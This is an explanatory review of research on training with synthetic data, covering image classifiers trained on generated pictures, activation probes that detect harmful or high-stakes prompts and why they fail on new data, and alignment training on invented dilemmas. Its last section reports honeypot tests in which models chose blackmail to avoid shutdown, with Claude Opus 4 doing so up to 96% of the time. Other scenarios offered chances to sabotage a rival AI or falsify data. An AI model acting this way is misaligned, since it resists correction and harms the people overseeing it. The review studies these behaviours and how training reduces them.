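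The decline over time is less regular than the shortfall. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older versions, and the Turbo models, which generate a picture in four steps instead of fifty, did worse than their age would suggest. The researchers used the same setting throughout for how strongly a picture should follow its prompt, which may have suited some generators better than others. Still, the trend also appeared when they trained networks to locate objects. Average precision, the usual score for that task, was 20.2 with real training photographs. Across five of the generators, in order of release, it fell from 11.9 with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.1 with pictures from Qwen-Image.

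### Texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried to find out what was wrong with the generated pictures by removing some of the information in them and checking whether the shortfall shrank. They made each change to the real photographs as well, so that every comparison had its own baseline.

In one test, the researchers replaced each image with a depth map, an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is, which preserves shapes but contains no colours or surface textures. In another, they used BagNet, a network that processes an image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can't use the overall shape of an object. If the textures in generated pictures cause the shortfall, it should be smaller with depth maps and remain large with patches.

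They also filtered the images by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies and fur has many high ones. The highest frequency that a grid of pixels can represent is one full cycle every two pixels, known as the Nyquist frequency. The low-pass images kept frequencies up to a fifth of this limit, and the high-pass images kept those from four-fifths upwards. (The paper prints the two definitions the other way round, evidently by mistake.)

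The shortfall seemed to come from texture and fine detail. Compared with ordinary images, it was smaller with depth maps and much larger with patches. It was also larger on high-pass images than on low-pass ones.

Another experiment by Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggests that lost detail explains only a small part of the problem. Generators of this kind work on a compressed version of a picture and use a variational autoencoder to turn it back into pixels. The researchers compressed and restored the real photographs with the autoencoders of three generators, then trained on the restored images.

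| Training photographs | Ordinary images | High-pass images | Low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Restored by Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Restored by Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Restored by Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression badly damaged fine detail but lowered scores on ordinary images by only about three points. The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux were almost equally harmful, yet classifiers trained on pictures from those generators scored 45.5% and 19.3% respectively, so compression can't explain the difference. Other stages of generation may damage textures further.

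### Density and coverage

The pictures may also lack variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with two quantities, density and coverage. Both use a small region around each real photograph that contains only similar images, with similarity measured using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Density counts how often generated pictures fall inside these regions, and coverage is the share of regions that contain at least one generated picture.

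Suppose there are ten real photographs of dogs. If a generator draws ten pictures that all fall where the regions of three photographs overlap, there are 30 hits, so density is high, but coverage is only 30%. This generator has collapsed onto a few typical dogs. If it instead draws one picture in each region and none of the regions overlap, there are ten hits, but coverage is 100%. If all ten pictures fall outside every region, both measures are zero, and the generator is drawing something that doesn't look like the photographs.

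Classifiers did better on photographs when their training pictures had lower density and higher coverage. Many of the worst generators had high density, a sign of collapse. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana, another of the thirteen generators, were low on both measures, which suggests that their pictures as a group differed from photographs. This fits the samples in the paper, where Stable Diffusion XL leaned towards art-like images when the prompt was short and newer generators tended to centre the object against a plain or blurred background.

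Collapse may also explain why some generators had such high scores on their own pictures. If a generator produces nearly the same goldfish every time, the test pictures are close copies of the training pictures, and a network can recognise them without having learned much about goldfish.

### More detailed prompts

Varying the prompts given to a single generator is a better way to test whether lack of variety causes the shortfall. Comparing different generators can't show this, because they differ in many other ways. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the background, the foreground and all visible objects, and added the description to the class name in the prompt.

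The longer prompts increased coverage, reduced density and improved accuracy on photographs. Results changed the most for generators that had done badly with class names. But captions made little difference for the patch-based network or on high-pass images, so the texture problem seems largely independent of the prompt.

The researchers give these results only as charts. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for another set of classifiers, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion. With 16 million training pictures, the classifiers reached 51% accuracy on ImageNet photographs when the prompts were class names and 60% when the prompts included captions, such as "a man holding a fish" for the tench. One million pictures from prompts with captions gave the same accuracy as eight million from class names, 50%, so adding more pictures made up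 only slowly for a narrow prompt.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback of the caption method. Their captions described the photographs that synthetic data is supposed to replace, so much of the added variety came from real data. A developer without photographs would have to invent the captions, and a language model used for this might repeat the same few scenes. When the researchers used only 100 different captions per class and made five pictures from each, the generators that relied most on captions gained less from additional pictures.

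### Adding artefacts to real photographs

Generated pictures differ from photographs in both content and texture. For example, a picture labelled "Airbus A320" may have the wrong number of engines. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) separated these problems by adding a generator's artefacts to real photographs.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on a public collection of captioned web images called LAION-2B, so they could compare its pictures with relevant photographs retrieved from its training data. They further trained a CLIP network on one kind or the other, then fitted a simple final layer using the real training photographs of each benchmark. On a test of aircraft types, the original CLIP scored 64.9%. The score rose to 68.7% with training on 139,000 generated pictures, and to 82.7% with training on the same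 number of retrieved photographs instead. The researchers needed 500,000 generated pictures to match the result from 15,000 photographs.

For the graded experiment, Geng and colleagues added random noise to each retrieved photograph and had Stable Diffusion remove it, as it does when it draws a new picture. The result shows roughly the same scene but has the generator's characteristic blurs and distortions. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the amount of noise, and therefore how much of the photograph the generator redraws. The researchers repeated the training at a range of settings.

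Any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft. From a setting of about 0.6, the redrawing could damage details that identify an aircraft, such as its engines and rear wheels. On ImageNet, whose classes are mostly easier to tell apart, accuracy did not fall significantly until the setting reached 0.5.

The experiment supports a causal claim because Geng and colleagues changed only the strength of the redrawing. The labels, the number of images and the benchmark photographs stayed the same. At low and moderate strengths, the objects and their arrangement did too, so differences in subject matter can't explain the loss in performance. Testing several strengths makes a chance result less likely than a single comparison would, and shows roughly how much distortion each task tolerates.

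But the experiment doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut from the artefacts, because redrawing also removes information. A network trained on pictures of aircraft with slightly smeared engines may do worse just because its training images never showed the engines clearly, even if it doesn't rely on the smears. The generator causes harm in both cases, but only relying on the smears is overfitting to its patterns.

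The content of the pictures also mattered. At a setting of 0.5, the photographs had heavy artefacts but the aircraft still had the right engines, and training on them worked much better than training on fully generated pictures. Even aircraft photographs with damaged details worked better than generated pictures, perhaps because they kept the composition of the originals.

### What a synthetic test can't rule out

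*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies how badly a binary classifier can do on photographs despite a good score on generated pictures. If a generator never produces anything like certain real inputs, two classifiers can agree on every synthetic picture and give opposite answers on all of those inputs, so no synthetic test, however large, can tell them apart.

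Researchers had a vision-language model caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used the captions to make 32,200 pictures with four recent generators. To show that classifiers can be accurate on generated pictures but fail on photographs, they trained classifiers on the generated pictures with correct labels and the photographs with inverted labels. These classifiers had an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated pictures and up to 99.25% on photographs.

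Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce a network like this, because it had to be trained on deliberately mislabelled photographs. It does show that a classifier can score well on generated pictures and still misclassify photographs. The network must also have been able to tell the two kinds of picture apart, because otherwise the two sets of labels would have contradicted each other and it could not have learned both. A separate detector trained to distinguish them was almost always right, even though many of the generated pictures look realistic to people.

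The researchers also prove a guarantee for classifiers whose output can't change abruptly between similar inputs. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for input x, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let L be the most that this score can change per unit of distance. Let f\*(x) and L\* be the same quantities for the true log-odds of the label. Around each synthetic input that the classifier gets right, draw a ball with radius

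r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\*).

Neither the classifier's answer nor the best possible answer can change within this ball, so they still agree there. If U is the union of all the balls, then

real error − lowest possible real error ≤ P(a real input lies outside U).

The guarantee is strong when synthetic examples lie close to most real inputs, a condition similar to high coverage. But a developer usually can't calculate the guarantee, because f\* is unknown.

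Ordinary training produced much better results than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of 14 types only on synthetic pictures, then tested them on both synthetic and real ones. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic pictures also tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where error on synthetic pictures accounted for 92% of the variance in error on real ones.

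This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier table, in which Qwen-Image had one of the highest synthetic scores and the lowest real one, because the two studies compared different things. Odunlami and colleagues compared networks using the same generator, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared generators using the same network. A synthetic test may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing a network but a poor one for choosing a generator. A strong correlation also doesn't make the synthetic and real errors equal, since it would be perfect even if every network's real error were ten times its synthetic error.

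Even with a fixed generator and a fixed type of network, chance can greatly affect the results. In a simpler version of the problem, with points on a plane instead of pictures, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the synthetic points away from the real ones. At one intermediate distance, some training runs reached the lowest possible error on real points and others did no better than guessing.

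### Tests on unusual photographs

An average score on ordinary photographs doesn't show which kinds of input a network handles badly. Singh and colleagues therefore used several sets of unusual images to compare networks trained only on generated pictures with networks trained on photographs.

One set contained photographs with common corruptions such as motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Another had familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, such as an airplane in a forest. A third, designed to measure dependence on backgrounds, had two versions of each photograph, one with a background from the object's own class and one with a background from another class. A network that relies on the background should do much worse on the second version.

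The table compares two pairs of networks. The first pair is ViT-B, a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and SynViT-B, its counterpart trained on 16 million generated pictures. The second pair is CLIP and SynCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on generated pictures and captions.

| Test | ViT-B | SynViT-B | CLIP | SynCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 76.8% | 51.0% | 68.3% | 55.1% |
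| Share of that accuracy kept on corrupted photographs | 70% | 50% | 67% | 43% |
| Share of accuracy on common scenes kept when two features were unusual | 50% | 50% | 63% | 54% |
| Points lost when the background came from another class | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The networks trained on generated pictures were not generally more fragile than those trained on photographs. They depended no more on backgrounds, and SynViT-B did as well as ViT-B in unusual settings, relative to its lower baseline accuracy. ResNet-50, an older type of network, was an exception on backgrounds, losing 8.5 points when trained on generated pictures and 5.7 when trained on photographs.

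Corrupted photographs were the clear weakness of classifiers trained on generated pictures. Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary photo collections include some blurred and noisy images, whereas generated pictures currently lack them. If so, the cleanness of generated pictures is itself an artefact. Faint noise also caused the 2017 CAPTCHA recognisers to fail, but here the comparison with networks trained on photographs makes it more likely that the synthetic data is responsible. The training method also matters, though, since MAE, a network that learned from photographs by filling in hidden parts, kept only 51% of its accuracy.

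Another diagnostic set contains about 1,200 images in which an object has the shape of one class and the texture of another. Networks trained on generated pictures tended to classify these images by shape more often than those trained on photographs. People also rely mainly on shape, and earlier research had linked this tendency to better performance on corrupted images, yet the networks trained on generated pictures did badly on corrupted images. Singh and colleagues point out that generated pictures may have too little variety of texture for a network to learn much from it, which would be consistent with the poor results of the patch-based network. A preference for shape on this set can therefore result from a gap in the training data as well as from better recognition of objects.

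### Mixing real and generated pictures

Most of these experiments used generated pictures alone, but developers often combine them with real ones. Singh and colleagues compared versions of CLIP trained on photographs, generated pictures or a mixture of both, with the total fixed at 371 million images.

| Measure | Photographs | Generated pictures | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 66% | 55% | 66% |
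| Share of accuracy kept on corrupted photographs | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Share of accuracy kept when two features were unusual | 61% | 54% | 61% |
| Share of answers based on shape | 52% | 58% | 60% |

Classifiers trained on the mixture matched those trained on photographs alone on the first three measures, even though the mixture contained fewer photographs. With only 64 million training images, they did slightly better on ordinary accuracy (56% against 55%) and considerably better in unusual settings (61% against 52%). Each comparison used the same number of images, so a larger training set can't explain these results.

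Medical studies show a similar pattern. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies that trained diagnostic models on synthetic medical images. Adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with a median improvement of 4.3% in accuracy and 5.3% in recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. These are relative changes, so an accuracy of 80% would rise to about 83.4%. For outlining organs or tumours, the median improvement in the usual overlap score was only 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone lowered that score by a median of 10.2%.

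The quality of the studies limits the reliability of these medians. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 38% of the studies to have a low overall risk of bias. More than 80% did not fully report both sample sizes and a measure of variation, so the reviewers could not combine the results in a formal meta-analysis. They also found weaknesses in how studies separated the data used for generation from the data used for validation. If a generator learns from the test patients' scans, its pictures can pass information about those patients to the classifier. This contamination would exaggerate the benefit of synthetic images. The reviewers compared training on real and synthetic images together with training on real images alone, so their medians don't show whether simpler methods, such as rotating or cropping the real images, would have helped as much.

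Synthetic images can sometimes replace real ones almost completely. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, researchers trained classifiers to recognise types of leukaemia and replaced the real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%. Accuracy on real patients' images stayed stable as the synthetic share rose. The classifiers were pretrained, so they did not have to learn everything from the synthetic images. Distinguishing a few types of bone marrow sample is also a much narrower task than recognising 200 kinds of object.

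Adding generated images to real ones can also lower accuracy, as Geng and colleagues found when they added generated pictures of aircraft to their full set of 139,000 retrieved photographs. They already had many relevant photographs, whereas medical researchers often use generators because they have few.

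## Safety detectors trained on prompts written for the purpose

A probe is a classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. These are the numbers that the model's layers compute while it processes a text. A typical probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the text, for example as harmful, if the total is above a threshold. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a developer can check every conversation with almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyber attacks.

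Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. Checkervarty (2026) says in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that developers almost always use synthetic conversations, because labelled real ones are scarce for the behaviour they most want to catch.

### Near-perfect probes that failed on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven open language models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Each training set combined one public collection of harmful prompts with one collection of ordinary prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a held-out fifth of the same data.

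The out-of-distribution test used harmless training prompts from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were then tested on three other collections, one harmless and two harmful. The table shows the probes' accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Language model | Harmful training prompts | Held-out prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
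|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

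Every probe caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and in AdvBench. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could cause a probe to miss harmful prompts even if they still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but in nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

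The format of the prompts may partly explain this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca has instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could tell the two datasets apart by separating questions from commands, and it would then classify a harmful command in AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test whether probes use this particular rule.

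When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right on 96.5–100% of each collection. They could therefore recognise harmful prompts, but the probes did not pick this up from the models' activations.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether people, templates or language models wrote the harmful prompts in their training collections. Their result shows that probes can overfit to a narrow collection, but not that synthetic text was the cause. The only data they identify as model-written are two test sets, which GPT-4o produced for the experiments described next.

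### Word counts and cleaned prompts

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were using surface patterns, so they compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple text classifier. It counts how often single words, or sequences of two or three words, occur in each class of training prompt, and picks the class in which a new prompt's wording is more typical. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

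As with the hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence inference, this shows that the clues exist, but not that the probes relied on them. Running naive Bayes on the new datasets too would have shown whether it fails in the same way as the probes.

The next experiment used a diagnostic set for wording patterns. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for every cleaned prompt was therefore "harmless". GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer followed the original pattern. These are the results for HarmBench, from probes trained on HarmBench and Alpaca:

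| Language model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across four harmful collections, the probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of the cleaned, harmless prompts (8–37% accuracy). Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical structure and phrasing of the harmful prompts.

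The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The accuracies on cleaned HarmBench prompts are all multiples of 0.5%, which fits a test on all 200 prompts but not on a held-out fifth. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have included cleaned versions of the training prompts in the test. If so, most of the cleaned prompts were near copies of prompts the probe had learned to label as harmful, and memorising individual examples could have caused many of the errors.

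The recovery after rephrasing is also ambiguous, because these probes labeled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless in the earlier test, and "harmless" was the right answer here. A useful control would have been to rephrase the original harmful prompts and check whether the probes still flagged them.

The evidence for the other pattern, trigger words, is more direct. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40–80% of these, so they did not classify every unfamiliar prompt as safe. In the earlier test, they flagged only 5–21% of Dolly's harmless prompts, and the alarming words are the most likely reason for the difference.

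### Matched pairs of synthetic conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had much better results with probes trained entirely on synthetic data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

Their first attempt produced obvious artefacts. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They then changed the procedure:

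1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic, the same kind of people and similar length. In one pair about teachers and students, a class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin.
2. For each pair of situations, GPT-4o wrote a pair of messages that were as similar as possible in other respects. The researchers varied the language, tone, length and style from pair to pair.
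3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence. The researchers removed messages with middling ratings or low confidence.
4. They trained a classifier on word counts, looked up the words it found most useful, such as "minor" and "trivial", and removed the messages that depended on them most.

About 8,000 messages remained. The filtering probably left some clues, since McKenzie and colleagues report that a word-count classifier classified 88.9% of the training data correctly. They don't make clear whether they measured this before or after the last step.

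They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets. Five contain real text: conversations between people and a chatbot, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, ToolACE, is a synthetic dataset of chatbots using software tools. The average length of a text ranged from 23 to 804 tokens across the six datasets, compared with 99 in the training data.

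McKenzie and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged about 0.916 on the six other datasets, including 0.95 on the chatbot conversations and 0.90 on the provocative prompts. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic messages did far worse on the other datasets, which suggests that the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' study did not include this comparison.

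The probe still made mistakes that seemed to come from shortcuts. It labelled a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious case. The probe also performed poorly when false alarms had to be rare. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model the researchers tried as a detector.

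The test also favoured the probe in two ways. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous examples from the test datasets, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The probe may therefore have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. When the researchers labelled 20 examples from each dataset by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable, but "high-stakes" is a vague category.

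### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Wang and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe should detect | Harmful prompts | High-stakes conversations |
| Source of the two classes | Two separate collections | Matched pairs from one generator |
| Amount of data | At most 500 prompts per collection | About 8,000 messages |
| Activations used | Last token, last layer | All tokens, a middle layer |
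| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |

When harmful and harmless prompts come from separate sources, a detector can easily learn to predict the label from signs of the source instead of from the harm itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Most of these datasets contained only harmful prompts or only harmless ones.

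Fomin also trained probes to detect malicious prompts, leaving out each dataset in turn for testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. McKenzie and colleagues' probe dropped by almost the same amount, though the tasks are different and the match may be a coincidence. Evidently, probes for harmful prompts don't have to collapse on new data if they train on many datasets. Taking the two classes from separate sources can't explain the whole drop, since Fomin found a large drop even on datasets that contained both classes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add that the dataset-specific features Fomin identified did not turn out to cause the drop.

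The effect of the training data is clearest on HarmBench. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a linear probe for Gemma-3-27B, trained on the WildGuardTrain dataset, detected 99% of 200 HarmBench prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model detected 16.5% or none. The two studies took activations from different layers, but the training data is the more likely reason for the gap, because when Wang and colleagues tried several layers on other models, detection on a new dataset never rose above 46%. The WildGuardTrain probe also raised many false alarms on another dataset, where only a third of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

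The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast. Fomin's standard probe for Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 43% of HarmBench prompts correctly when it had not been trained on that dataset. A similar probe in David and Fomin's study had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench. Harmful prompts can therefore usually score higher than harmless ones even when most of the harmful ones fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results can't be compared directly with McKenzie and colleagues'.

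High stakes may also be an unusually easy concept to transfer. Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. With real examples, the typical AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for replies that could harm someone and 0.59 for replies that followed the user's instruction. The order was the same with synthetic examples, so it doesn't depend on the generator. Harmful replies aren't the same as harmful prompts, but the result is a reason not to assume that McKenzie and colleagues' success extends to other concepts.

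Checkervarty's study also measured how much worse probes can perform when their training data is synthetic. Four language models wrote examples from a general description of instruction following. Probes trained on 590 of these examples averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on the evaluation data. Probes of the same type trained on the evaluation data reached 0.98 on held-out parts of it, so the limits of this type of probe can't explain the lower score.

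Matching the wording of harmful and harmless prompts helps but doesn't remove the problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words. On XSTest prompt types held out of training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

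The HarmBench results make varied training data the best-supported explanation. None of these studies changed only the pairing of the examples, so it is not clear how much of McKenzie and colleagues' success came from their matched pairs.

### Long inputs and conversations with several turns

Most of these tests used short prompts, but a deployed detector also receives long documents and conversations. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyber attacks on inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made these inputs by adding large amounts of code to short requests. The table shows error rates for four types of probe. All but the third trained only on shorter inputs.

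| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last probe avoided most of the drop on long attacks without any long training inputs, so the main cause was the way the other probes combined their scores. A harmful request of a few words hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A tester could easily mistake this drop for overfitting to the training prompts. The training data also mixed real traffic, prompts written by experts and synthetic conversations, so the result is weak evidence about synthetic data in particular. Long training inputs worked slightly better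 than the windows but made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues also tested detectors on synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a detector, missed 14%. The probes were trained on other synthetic conversations of this kind, so their error rates on conversations with real attackers could be higher.

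*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of detectors, not necessarily probes, that were trained on templated conversations. The researchers tested them on three-turn attacks written by people, mixed with 222 harmless real chats of the same length. Two of the detectors had an AUROC of 0.49 or less, no better than guessing. Another, CRA-Net, reached 0.929, and Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model, reached 0.997. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different sources, so differences in style may have raised or lowered any of these scores.

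## Alignment training on invented dilemmas

Developers use synthetic data to shape how a language model behaves, as well as to train the detectors that monitor it. Anthropic has had its Claude models write tens of thousands of fictional dilemmas as training material. It checks the outcome partly with honeypot evaluations, which test whether a model misbehaves in fictional scenarios that give it the opportunity.

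In the best-known of these scenarios, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it can prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing the chief technology officer. In the original study, all the leading models tested, which came from several companies, were surprisingly likely to choose blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes.

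*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, explains how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. It includes a transcript in which a model with the goal of serving American interests discovers that Kyle, who is about to decommission it, is having an affair. The model calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" but reasons that decommissioning would permanently end its work towards that goal.

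Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it from pretraining text.

### A gap left by chat training

Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations with a user. In the blackmail scenario, the model instead uses tools to read and send emails on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the research sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

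They also tested whether more varied training conversations would help. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts (the background instructions that a developer gives a model). The user's message stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but performance on the honeypots still improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Evidently, what the model learned from the original chats was too closely tied to their format. Because the researchers added the tools and changed the system prompts together, it is unclear which change mattered more.

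### Training on similar dilemmas

The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training on scenarios like those in the test. Claude generated dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers collected responses, had a language model remove those in which the AI misbehaved, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest.

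These examples all showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test, but training on them only reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three honeypot evaluations from 22% to 15%. One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most of the test scenarios, so it learned little from its own filtered responses.

For the next version, the researchers generated better responses with temporary instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them.

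The resulting responses discussed ethics at greater length. In one, an AI facing replacement because of an unfair performance measure considers altering the data. It identifies this as falsification and plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through proper channels. A response written without the extra instructions discusses a proposed act of sabotage in two sentences and is mostly about the AI's goals.

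Training on the improved responses cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. The table compares these results with those for a different kind of data, conversations in which a user asks for advice.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, misbehaviour filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
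| Similar dilemmas, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The comparison supports this fairly well, because the good and the mediocre responses both show an AI that resists temptation, and a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results. But the temporary instructions also called for honesty, obedience to rules and deference to humans, so the responses may have differed in what they recommended as well as in how much reasoning they contained.

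The honeypots are close to an in-distribution test for a model trained on similar dilemmas. Anthropic's broader test is an automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor puts the model through a wide range of simulated situations and a judge model scores its behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with instruction following, where training on a benchmark's own constraint types raised the benchmark score more than it improved the general skill.

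Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

### Advice to users

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model what to do.

In one example, picked at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often. The current rule requires approval for any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and recent attacks have moved too fast for the approval process. The architect asks what the threshold should be. Claude declines to give a number, saying that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should help decide. It suggests automating only defences that are easy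 to reverse, and asks whether approval could be made faster.

To generate these conversations, the researchers used a series of steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, into sections.
2. Claude invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
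5. Claude wrote a response, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
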